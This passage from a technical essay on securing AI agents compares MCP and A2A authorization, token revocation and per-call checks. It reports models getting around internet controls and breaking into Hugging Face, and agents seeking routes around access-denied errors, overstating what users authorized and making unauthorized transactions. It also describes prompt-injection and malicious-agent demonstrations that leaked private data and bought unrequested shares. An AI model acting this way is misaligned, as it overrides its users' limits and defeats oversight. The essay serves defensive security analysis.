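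One of these involves conversations. A2A lets an agent group related tasks under a context identifier, so later tasks can draw on earlier ones. It requires the billing agent to check who may see a task, but has no such rule for a context. If another customer's agent learns the identifier of the conversation about Maria's bills, it can start its own task in that conversation, and the billing agent may answer using what Maria's agent said earlier. The other agent's messages also become part of the history that the billing agent uses in its later answers to Maria's agent.

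Another weakness is that identity gets lost along a chain of agents, because each agent authenticates only its immediate caller. If an agent three steps away asks for a credential, the request that reaches Maria seems to come from her own agent, with nothing to show who wants it or why. A dishonest agent in the middle can keep the credential she sends back. Delegation chains are meant to solve this problem, and Lotfi and colleagues recommend a signed token that records the originator and the chain.

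They also built formal models of these two weaknesses and of a third, in which an agent advertises skills it doesn't have. In each model, the attack worked with A2A's existing protections and failed once they added the missing rule. They reported the first two weaknesses to the A2A project, whose steering committee is working with them on changes.

These results show that a compliant A2A agent can be vulnerable, but not that most are. A2A leaves authorization to the receiving agent, so a careful supplier could check who owns a conversation without being required to. The attacker also has to know the context identifier. For the chain of agents, Lotfi and colleagues suggest using OAuth Token Exchange with sender-constrained credentials. Lombardo could fairly reply that this is still assembly, done by A2A's designers instead of by each company. But a company can't do it alone, because every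 agent in the chain has to pass the record on.

A2A seems to have no counterpart to Zhou and colleagues' tests of real logins. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million web domains and found only 310 valid Agent Cards. Based on the cards' text, they rated 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious (its description said the agent should be callers' top recommendation). They didn't test whether the agents behind the cards check their callers. The small number of cards suggests that most A2A agents are not on the public web or don't publish a card at the standard address, so a scan like Zhou and colleagues' would find few to test.

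### What would settle the question

The evidence so far suggests that MCP's failures come more from deployment than from design, mainly because many servers skipped checks that OAuth has had for years. A2A's failures seem to come more from design, but the evidence for that is a formal analysis, with no count of real failures.

Both of the large MCP studies also predate the current rules. Padilla's last scan ran four days before the July 28 revision, which deprecated open registration, and no one seems to have measured servers built to that revision yet. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that servers from MCP's first year probably still rely on assumptions the specification has dropped. Open registration won't disappear quickly either, since it remains available for authorization servers that don't support its replacement, Client ID Metadata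 Documents (noze, *MCP 2026-07-28*). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the revision also requires a client that registers this way to state whether it is a web or a native application, so that the server can check its return address accordingly.

Metadata documents make impersonation harder, but an attacker can still publish one on their own domain and persuade Maria to approve it. If researchers repeated Zhou and colleagues' test on servers that use these documents, they might find no cases of the malicious-registration flaw, by definition, even though a similar attack still worked.

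In a better test, researchers would separate servers built to the July 2026 revision into those that pass a conformance test and those that fail it, then attempt the same account takeovers on both groups. MCP's maintainers have invited Yang and colleagues to contribute their software to such a test. The sample should include enterprise servers like the 316 that Zhou and colleagues couldn't reach, which would require the owners' permission. Researchers should count successful takeovers, not missing parameters, because a missing parameter may make no difference to an attacker.

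If takeovers almost disappeared among the conforming servers, Lombardo would be right about MCP, and the remaining work would be to get the other servers to conform. If takeovers were nearly as common on conforming servers as on the others, the rules would be missing something. For A2A, researchers could try Lotfi and colleagues' eleven attacks on working agents that conform to version 1.0. If most suppliers had added the missing checks on their own, the gaps in the specification would matter much less in practice.

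## What happens when the token is valid and the action is harmful

A server that passes every conformance test can still carry out a harmful request. Suppose that at 09:40 the payments server receives a request to pay €1,200, with a token that names Maria and includes `payments:create`. At least four different things could have gone wrong:

- An intruder has stolen the token and is sending the request from another machine.
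- The invoice agent is honest but misled. It read the bill with the hidden text and is paying the attacker's account.
- The invoice agent is overreaching. Maria asked it to pay this week's bills, but one supplier won't deliver until the company settles an older bill, so the agent pays that one too. Maria is disputing the older bill.
- The agent's developer built it to do harm. Maria took it for a useful bookkeeping program and approved its access, and it is now paying its developer.

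| Situation | Issuer, validity, audience and scope | Proof of the caller's key, if the server requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen token | Pass, because the token is genuine | Fails, unless the thief can also use the key |
| Misled agent | Pass, because Maria let this agent create payments | Passes, because the rightful caller is sending the request |
| Overreaching agent | Pass, because `payments:create` covers both bills | Passes, for the same reason |
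| Agent built to do harm | Pass, because Maria approved this client | Passes, because the key really is this client's |

Requiring callers to prove they hold the right key exposes most thieves, but no token check can distinguish the other three situations from each other or from an ordinary payment. The company needs to know which one it faces because the remedies differ. Revoking a stolen token stops the thief, but if the company revokes a misled agent's token and issues a new one, the agent will attach the new token to the next bad request.

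### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses connect it to their systems, such as the customer databases they keep with Salesforce. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many of these databases. This was a real attack, unlike the two demonstrations described later.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thefts began as early as August 8 and continued until at least August 18. Google, their employer, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The attacker exported large volumes of data and queried records of customer accounts, sales opportunities, support cases and users, then searched the data for passwords, Amazon Web Services keys and access tokens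 for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues think the main purpose was to collect such credentials, so the damage may have spread well beyond the copied records.

The tokens used in the thefts were genuine, and the customers had connected Drift to their databases themselves. The thefts did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, and nothing in Google's account suggests that Drift's language model misbehaved. Information outside the tokens gave the attacker away. Of the 20 network addresses that Google published, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. One of the attacker's programs also sent the name `Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher` with its requests.

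On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift. The Hacker News reports that the attacker had refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so short-lived access tokens alone might not have ended the thefts sooner.

Limits on what each token covered did help. The attacker also held tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on August 9 to read mail in very few Google Workspace accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attacker could reach only accounts that had been specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

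### A misled agent on GitHub

Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 26, 2025) how an agent can leak private data through its user's valid access. Its researchers set up a GitHub account with one public code repository and several private ones. Anyone can file a bug report on a public repository, so the researchers filed one that contained planted instructions.

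The researchers then asked Claude 4 Opus, connected to GitHub's official MCP server, to look at the repository's open bug reports. The agent read the planted text, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a public proposed change to the game. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. They had prepared the repositories for the demonstration, so there was no outside victim.

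The user's access covered every step, from reading bug reports and private repositories to proposing a change to a public repository. The harm came from combining these steps in that order. Claude Desktop, the application used, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs point out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring the calls.

The server's code has no flaw, so Invariant Labs conclude that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching it. But the token could have been narrower. Ganesan traces the leak to a single token that covered every repository the user could reach, and expects that the Agent Authenticator would have contained it by restricting the agent to named repositories. This is untested, and it assumes that the user names only the public repository. A developer who wants help moving a fix from private code to a public project would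 have to name both, and the grant would then allow the same leak.

Invariant Labs proposes a rule that would limit an agent to one repository per session. The rule would block the private read even if the token allowed it, but it would also block the developer whose fix involves a second repository.

### Agents that overreach

Agents can also exceed their authority when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, partly by using valid credentials they had found exposed online.

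Overreach in office work is less dramatic and easier to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reports tests in which models used workplace software for email, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks were meant to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. OpenAI ran them with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default, a set of instructions that tells the model when to stop and ask the user.

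| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Astra is clearly better than its predecessor, but the 4.3% means that about one in 23 of the relevant tests ended in a transaction that no one had authorized, even with the policy in place. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs behind these rates. The rates for ordinary work are probably lower, because the test tasks were difficult.

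An overreaching agent may also try to get around a server that correctly refuses it. In another test OpenAI reports, the model met a barrier such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, both at their highest reasoning setting. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the outer safeguards it uses in its products. But if the payments server sends the invoice agent a 403, the agent may try to get the bill paid another way, such as by asking the currency agent. The payments server would then receive a second request for the same payment, from a caller that has the necessary scope.

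Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes similar behavior in the company's internal use. In rare cases the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Anthropic found this and a related problem in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and says the model was trying to finish the user's task. This is a practical reason for Kasselman and colleagues' rule that an agent's own report of a user's click doesn't count as authorization.

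### A malicious agent in an A2A conversation

If an agent built to do harm calls the payments server itself, its token at least identifies the culprit. In October 2025, the security company Palo Alto Networks published an A2A demonstration that shows how such an agent can avoid presenting a token at all.

The researchers built a financial assistant that could view a user's investments and buy shares. For market news it relied on a research assistant, a separate agent that the researchers had made malicious. When the user asked for a briefing on the AI market, the financial assistant passed the request on. Before it answered, the research assistant sent several messages of its own:

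- In one version it asked a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation.
- In the other version it presented extra steps as part of processing the request. The financial assistant bought 10 shares that the user had not asked for.

The user got the news briefing both times. An ordinary chat window would probably not have shown the messages between the two agents.

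A service that executed the share purchase would have received a request from the financial assistant, with the assistant's own credential. To the service, this would look the same as a request from the misled agent on GitHub. Unlike a planted bug report, which is fixed text, a malicious agent can read each answer and adjust its next message.

The demonstration also shows a limit of delegation chains. The user delegated authority to the financial assistant, which in turn delegated the news request to the research assistant. The instruction to buy shares went the other way, from the research assistant to the financial assistant. A chain attached to the purchase would therefore list only the user and the financial assistant, and an investigator who relied on it would not see the research assistant's name.

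Palo Alto Networks say that the attack reveals no vulnerability in A2A itself and that they have not seen anyone use the attack outside the laboratory. They recommend signed Agent Cards to guard against impostors, but accept that a signature doesn't stop someone from subverting a trusted agent. A signature wouldn't expose the research assistant either, since its developer could sign an accurate card for it. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates a simpler attack that plants the instructions in the card itself.

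### How often models follow planted instructions

Both demonstrations used models or software from 2025, and newer models resist planted instructions much better. The most useful recent figures come from a benchmark that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, built from attacks in public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Gray Swan kept attacks that had worked on many models, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample of those attempts.

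Anthropic and OpenAI both published results in September 2026, on 1,804 and 1,810 attacks. The attacks try to make an agent leak data, destroy it, compromise a system or move money. The figures below are the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds, averaged over the scenarios:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
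| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison were between 24% and 53%. Small differences in the table mean little, because the two sets of attacks weren't quite identical and the models ran with different safeguards. In 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, for example, a safety classifier handed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs in total, at about the same rate whichever model handled the request.

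For the invoice agent, the closest part of the benchmark is tool use, where Fable 5.1's rate within 15 attempts was 0.0%. It would be a mistake to conclude that the problem is solved. These are fixed attacks, and a real attacker can adapt. Anthropic also report a test with an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It got 200 attempts at each scenario:

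| Model, with extended reasoning | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |

So Anthropic's most robust model on the fixed benchmark did far worse than Sonnet 5 against this attacker. With the injection detectors that Anthropic uses in many of its products, Fable 5.1's figures fell to 2.05% and 18 scenarios. The test favors the attacker, who practiced on the same scenarios and could fail 199 times without consequences. Someone sending false bills usually can't practice on the company's own agent, but they can send the same bill to a thousand companies and may need only one success.

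The program around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 mostly older models as command-line agents. In 26,220 runs without added defenses, the planted instructions had an average success rate of 19.6% across the models, and 12.6% for GPT-5.4. They list Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 3.2% but warn that a spending cap cut its runs short, so the low figure isn't evidence of robustness. When they repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models inside two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 102 (22.4%) still worked.

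In their most worrying result for someone in Maria's position, the attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, now an old model. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of all attacked runs, and often treated a planted instruction as another step of the job. An invoice agent that behaved this way would pay the week's bills as asked and also pay the attacker, and Maria would see that the task was finished.

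These rates are of little use to the payments server because it has no information about which model and surrounding program make up the agent. The rates also apply only to agents that have read a planted instruction, and none of these tests measured how many real bills contain one.

### What each view would have changed

No one seems to have replayed these cases with the proposed controls in place, so every judgment in the table below is an inference. A few need more explanation than fits in a cell.

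A delegation chain that only records who delegated to whom would have added almost nothing in the Drift case, because there was only one step, from the customer to Drift. Niyikiza's format might have stopped the thief, but only because it ties tokens to a private key, which ordinary sender-constrained tokens also do. With either kind of token, the key would have helped only if Drift had stored it where the attacker couldn't reach it, and Google's account doesn't describe how Drift stored its credentials.

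Whether per-action authorization would have helped depends on where the check ran. The Drift attacker sent requests straight to Salesforce, so a check beside Drift's agent would have missed them all. In the A2A case, the service that buys the shares receives an ordinary order, but a check beside the financial assistant has access to the user's request, which was only for news. The version in which the assistant leaked its earlier conversation would be much harder to catch with that check, because an answer to another agent's question is just text, and agents have to answer some questions to do their work.

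Palo Alto Networks considers human approval through a separate channel the most effective defense against the attack it developed. The existing CIBA standard provides such a channel, but a company using it still has to decide that buying shares requires approval.

| Case | Existing standards in full (inferred) | Recorded delegation chain (inferred) | Per-action authorization (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
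| Salesloft Drift, an attack with stolen tokens | Stopped, if the attacker couldn't use Drift's private keys. Otherwise limited by what each token covered. | Trace only, and with little to add, because Salesforce's logs already identified the Drift connection. | Limited. A check at Salesforce could have refused bulk exports or requests from Tor. |
| GitHub, a demonstration with a misled agent | Limited. A token for the public repository alone leaves nothing private to leak, but the user must choose it in advance. | Trace only. One agent made every call, so there was no later agent whose access the chain could narrow. | Stopped by the one-repository rule, which also blocks some legitimate work. |
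| Unauthorized transactions in OpenAI's workplace tests | Limited. Narrow scopes reduce the possible loss, and the user can refuse a purchase that needs separate approval. | Trace only. The chain shows which agent made the purchase, which was within its grant. | Limited. The check can enforce a spending cap exactly, but it has to interpret the same ambiguous instructions as the agent. |
| Share purchase over A2A, a demonstration with a malicious agent | Stopped only if company policy requires separate approval for trades. Signed cards and valid tokens make no difference. | No effect, and misleading as a trace, because the malicious agent isn't in the chain for the purchase. | Stopped, if the check can see the user's request, because buying shares is no part of a news briefing. |

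## Can live checks stop a harmful call before it takes effect?

A live check stops a harmful call only if it runs before the call takes effect and has enough information to detect the harm. Withdrawing an agent's token after the first bad payment is too late to stop that payment, but doing it quickly can limit the payments that follow.

### Who tells whom that a token is no longer good

Suppose the login service issues the invoice agent's token at 09:00 and the agent goes wrong at 09:10. The payments server can learn in several ways that it should stop accepting the token:

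| Mechanism | Who tells whom | When the payments server stops |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nobody, because the time is in the token | 10:00 |
| Introspection | The payments server asks the login service | At its first lookup after the withdrawal |
| Revocation request | The agent tells the login service | At its next lookup, if it does lookups |
| Global revocation (draft) | A security tool tells the login service | At its next lookup, if it does lookups |
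| Shared signals | The login service tells the payments server | When the message arrives |

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes a request for an application to send when it no longer needs its token, for instance because the user has logged out. A misled agent has no reason to send this request. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that a security tool could send instead, asking the login service to revoke all of a user's tokens. That would stop the invoice agent and every other agent working for Maria.

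Neither request reaches a payments server that checks JWTs by itself. For that case, Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest using short-lived tokens or having the login service send a message to the payments server. There was no standard for such a message in 2013.

There is one now. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework (SSF) carries messages from a transmitter to a receiver, and the two agree beforehand on the types of event and the subjects, as Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications*, explains. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP), define the events. The login service might send this one at 09:20:

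```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "iat": 1796116800,
  "jti": "event-4471",
  "sub_id": { "format": "opaque", "id": "invoice-agent-session-118" },
  "events": {
    ".../caep/event-type/risk-level-change": {
      "principal": "SESSION",
      "previous_level": "LOW",
      "current_level": "HIGH",
      "risk_reason": "PAYMENT_TO_UNKNOWN_ACCOUNT"
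    }
  }
}
```

The payments server decides how to respond to the higher risk, and might move the agent to a lower tier or refuse it altogether. Two other events require less interpretation. `session-revoked` ends a session, and `token-claims-change` reports new values for fields in a token the server has already accepted.

A company can't assume that its partners support all of these. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) has use cases for session revocation, credential changes and device compliance, but not for risk levels. Kasselman and colleagues require a receiver to enforce a withdrawal "without undue delay" but don't specify a time limit.

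### How many calls get through

Suppose the invoice agent makes 12 calls a minute. If the payments server checks only the signature and expiry, it will accept the token for another 50 minutes after the agent goes wrong, letting through 600 calls. If it uses introspection and stores each answer for 30 seconds, only about 6 calls get through once the login service has marked the token invalid. Richer notes that highly sensitive services can stop storing answers, which would block those 6 calls too but require a lookup on every call.

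But the login service has to find out first:

```
calls that get through = 12 × (minutes to detect the problem
                               + minutes for the news to arrive)
```

| Time to detect the problem | Signature and expiry only | Introspection, stored for 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 18 |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 126 |
| 40 minutes | 600 | 486 |

Introspection is a large improvement if detection takes one minute, but only a small one if it takes 40 minutes. If nobody notices within 50 minutes, the agent can use its refresh token to continue past 10:00.

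A fixed limit works even if no one has detected a problem. If every call were a payment of €1,200, the High tier's daily limit of €20,000 would stop the agent after 16 payments, in less than a minute and a half. For payments, the company would therefore gain more from a sensible limit than from faster revocation. Revocation matters more for calls that are hard to cap, such as reading customer records.

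### False alarms and trust tiers

Faster detection means automatic detection, which raises false alarms. Suppose a monitor watches 100,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

```
true alarms     = 0.90 × 10     = 9
false alarms    = 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000
harmful share of alarms = 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%
```

So about 111 of every 112 alarms concern a harmless call, even though the monitor sounds accurate.

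False alarms make the check a poor basis for automatically lowering an agent's trust tier. If 100 agents made the 100,000 calls, each agent would set off about 10 false alarms. A rule that demoted an agent after one alarm would demote nearly all of them, and the few harmful agents would be hard to find among the rest.

The same alarm can be good enough to justify holding a single payment. At two minutes each, a person could review all 1,009 alarms in about 34 hours and stop nine bad payments, worth €10,800 at €1,200 each. That may well be worth the time. A demotion is more serious because it affects all the agent's later work.

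The company could also demote an agent only when two monitors flag the same call. If both had the rates above and their errors were independent, they would both flag about 8 harmful calls and 10 harmless ones. Real monitors probably make many of the same mistakes, since an unusual but legitimate payment can trigger both.

### AgentCap: a new permission for each call

Holding a payment requires a check in front of the payments server. *AgentCap* (November 2026), which earlier sections mentioned for tracing where arguments come from, replaces the hour-long token with a signed permission for each call. The agent states the tool, the arguments and a purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine then checks, among other things, the agent's trust score, the source of sensitive arguments, and whether the agent has completed any required earlier steps. If every check passes, the engine issues a permission.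 In simplified form, one for Maria's payment might look like this:

```
{
  "id": "p-118",             "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "session": "s-42",         "action": "write",
  "resource": "payments",    "intent": "pay_bill",
  "trust": 0.8,              "issued": "09:20:00",
  "expires": "09:20:30",     "budget": 1,
  "requires": ["read_bill"], "deny_groups": ["financial_write"],
  "audit": "record-9071"
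}
```

The `trust` value is the score at the moment of issue, so even this token carries no information about how the agent behaves afterward. A gateway does the live check just before the call reaches the tool. It confirms that the permission hasn't expired or been revoked, has some budget left, and matches the agent, action and resource. With a permission that lasts 30 seconds and allows one call, an outdated score can't do much harm.

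AgentCap also keeps a running score outside the token. The score starts at 0.8, rises slightly after each normal call and loses 30% after each anomaly. If it drops far enough, AgentCap revokes permissions the agent already holds.

The researchers tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks that plant instructions in material an agent reads. They compared it with the same agent without AgentCap:

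| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with | User tasks done under attack, without → with | Tasks lost when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

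On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 78.35% of tasks under AgentCap and 68.04% under Progent, in which a language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request. Progent's rate was lower because its rules often blocked legitimate tool-call arguments that the model hadn't predicted. AgentCap adds little delay, with a median time of under 0.1 milliseconds to issue a permission and the same to verify one.

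These are good results, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers wrote the AgentDojo rules by hand after reading the descriptions of the user tasks, and a company can't read next month's tasks in advance. However, they froze the rules before the test and wrote none to match particular attacks. The attacks came from the benchmarks, so no attacker studied the rules and adapted to them. Each figure comes from a single run, on models that are no longer the latest.

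The running score was barely tested on ordinary work. Each of 23 trials with different settings included one legitimate request, which AgentCap allowed, but there is no false-alarm rate. One false alarm followed by two retries could shut out an honest agent. The false alarm would lower the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and AgentCap's example banking policy requires 0.8 for sending money. The agent would need 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8. If it retried the payment sooner, AgentCap would refuse and count the refusal as another anomaly. Two such retries would lower the score to 0.274, at which point AgentCap revokes everything and isolates the agent.

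### When an approval ends before the action

A check's result can also be correct when the check runs but out of date by the time the action happens. Suppose Maria approves a payment at 09:20, the enforcement point confirms her approval at 09:21, and she withdraws it a moment before the money moves. The bill and the account haven't changed, so a check on those still passes.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that the service check authority in the same indivisible step that makes the change. At least one complete justification must hold at that moment: a live approval for this exact action, current facts behind it, finished prerequisites, and a valid path to the service.

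"Complete" matters because separate checks can combine into an approval that nobody gave. Suppose Maria approves version 7 of a bill. The supplier then issues version 8, which her manager approves but later withdraws approval for. A service that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version will find Maria's and her manager's, and pay the bill even though no live approval covers version 8.

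Santos-Grueiro gives evidence of such problems in real products. In 17 security advisories for three agent products, a flaw that has since been fixed let the product do something its approval didn't cover. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered the action. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change, for example when someone rewrote an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is.

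One might hope that a capable agent would notice the change itself. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks, with instructions to act only while the approval and its conditions still held, and then changed one of those during the work. The table shows how often the model completed the task without authority:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
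| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. The figures without a signal look worse than they are, because in 22 of the 36 cases the model had no way to find out whether it still had permission. The status tool results are more revealing, because most of the models could have checked and often didn't. A notice worked well for the stronger models, but it can't help if the approval ends after the agent has sent its request.

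In a separate test of the services, Santos-Grueiro compared four ways of handling 24 requests, half of them unauthorized. All four allowed the 12 legitimate changes. With no check, all 12 unauthorized changes also went through. Checking the resource again just before the action helped little, since 9 still went through. The two designs that checked authority in the same step as the change let none through, but that result follows from the setup, because the service and the scoring used the same rule.

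The new component, CommitGate, adds less than a millisecond on average compared with a simpler authorizer making the same check, in a request that takes about 50 milliseconds. How much work it blocks depends on how many agents share a record. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other 15 failed because the first change made their approvals out of date. Those 15 would need new approvals even if their changes didn't conflict.

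When one service holds the approvals and another makes the change, the first issues a single-use reservation that expires soon. If the approver withdraws approval after that, the reservation can still work until it expires, which may be up to 10 seconds later with a 10-second window. A very short window can block legitimate work. In one setup with 16 workers, almost nothing finished within 100 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro tested withdrawals made before the reservation expired only in a scripted simulation, and didn't test outages of the approval service or deliberate overloading.

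### When the check reads a summary instead of the user's words

Many live checks compare an action with the user's request, so an attacker who can change the recorded request can change the decision. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that ordinary agent software makes this possible through compaction, in which a model summarizes the earlier part of a conversation that has grown too long. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted the summary as a user message. If the summary includes text from a planted document, a system like Progent then treats that text as the user's own words.

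In one test, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number as plain data. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Rules derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while rules derived from the user's own messages never allowed it.

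The proposed remedy is a gate that attaches a cryptographic code to each user message on arrival and copies the messages unchanged through every compaction. The rules come only from those messages, and the gate checks that none is missing, altered or out of order. If a check fails, the agent is not allowed to act. The agent still reads the summary. In the rent example, an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini paid the attacker in 33 of 80 episodes when the rules came from the summary. With the gate, it tried to pay 34 times, and the gate blocked every attempt.

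Fei and colleagues also ran 40 attacked episodes from AgentDojo with a smaller model:

| Source of the rules | What the agent reads | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest user message only | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | Summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
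| Gate | The user's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| User's request, no compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

The gate let no attack through when the agent read a summary, but this is weaker evidence for the gate than it seems, because moving the summary out of the user's position also stopped every attack, with almost the same number of completed tasks. When the agent worked from the user's messages alone, it completed many more tasks but also carried out one attack, which had also succeeded without compaction. Zero successful attacks in 40 independent episodes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

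The rent test is stronger evidence for the gate, because rules based only on the latest message did not restrict the payee in that test. The gate also withstood eight attacks aimed at it, including replayed messages. Verification takes 0.25 to 0.40 milliseconds per request, and the gate never withheld a legitimate user's messages in the tests. Fei and colleagues have not yet built it into a working product or tested it with several agents.

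For the invoice agent, the gate leaves a large gap, because Maria's instruction names no payee and the account has to come from a document. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any check that has only text to go on:

```
p_genuine − p_forged ≤ D
```

Here `p_genuine` is the chance that the check accepts an account number from a genuine document, and `p_forged` is the same chance for a forged one. `D` measures how far the two kinds of text differ, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1. If `D` is 0.1 and the check accepts 95% of genuine bills, it also accepts at least 85% of forged ones. A more capable model can't lower that minimum. To do so, the check needs information from outside the text, such as the company's supplier records or a signature on the bill.

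### Resources that an agent acquires

Some calls give the agent new powers. Suppose the invoice agent has permission to rent a small cloud computer for converting scanned bills. The order and payment are valid, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential for the company's whole cloud account. Nobody approved that access, and a check on the order couldn't have detected it.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, propose quarantining a newly acquired resource, finding out from the provider what the resource can actually do, and then deciding separately whether the agent may use it. On prepared sequences of events, their model accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a test with local Docker containers, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorized start.

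These results show that the design follows its own rules, but the tests didn't compare it with a competing system. They also didn't involve ordinary work at a live cloud provider, so it's unknown how often the quarantine would delay useful resources. The design requires every resource to pass through the quarantine and the provider to describe each one accurately.

### Harm from permitted calls

The inflated bill from a genuine supplier and the older bill that Maria is disputing would both still pass AgentCap's checks and get paid, because each has a permitted purpose, a known payee and an amount within the limit. If Maria told only her manager about the dispute, no check would have access to that information.

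Checks on tool calls also don't examine plain-text answers, such as the one in the A2A demonstration where the financial assistant revealed its earlier conversation. Some of the attacks that still worked against AgentCap with GPT-4o needed only a written reply. A later check can't take back information that has already left the company.

Live checks can also miss harmful combinations of permissions. AgentCap can forbid an agent from holding two dangerous permissions together, but only within one session. If an agent reads a confidential file on Monday, keeps a note in its memory and emails the note on Tuesday, it uses each permission in a separate session, so the rule doesn't apply. The AgentCap paper lists tracking information through memory as future work. Tool servers at two different companies have a similar problem, because each receives only half of the sequence of calls.

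### An experiment to decide between the views

None of these studies compared the three views on the same tasks. Their comparisons also don't separate the effect of which limits a system enforces from the effect of where it enforces them. AgentCap's unprotected baseline enforced no limits, so some of AgentCap's advantage may come from its list of trusted payees, which an ordinary payments server could also check.

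A better experiment would give every group the same spending limits and the same supplier list:

| Group | Controls |
|---|---|
| Existing standards | Short-lived, sender-constrained tokens with narrow scopes, separate approval for large payments, prompt revocation, and limits checked by the payments server |
| Delegation chain | The same, plus tokens that record and narrow authority at each handover |
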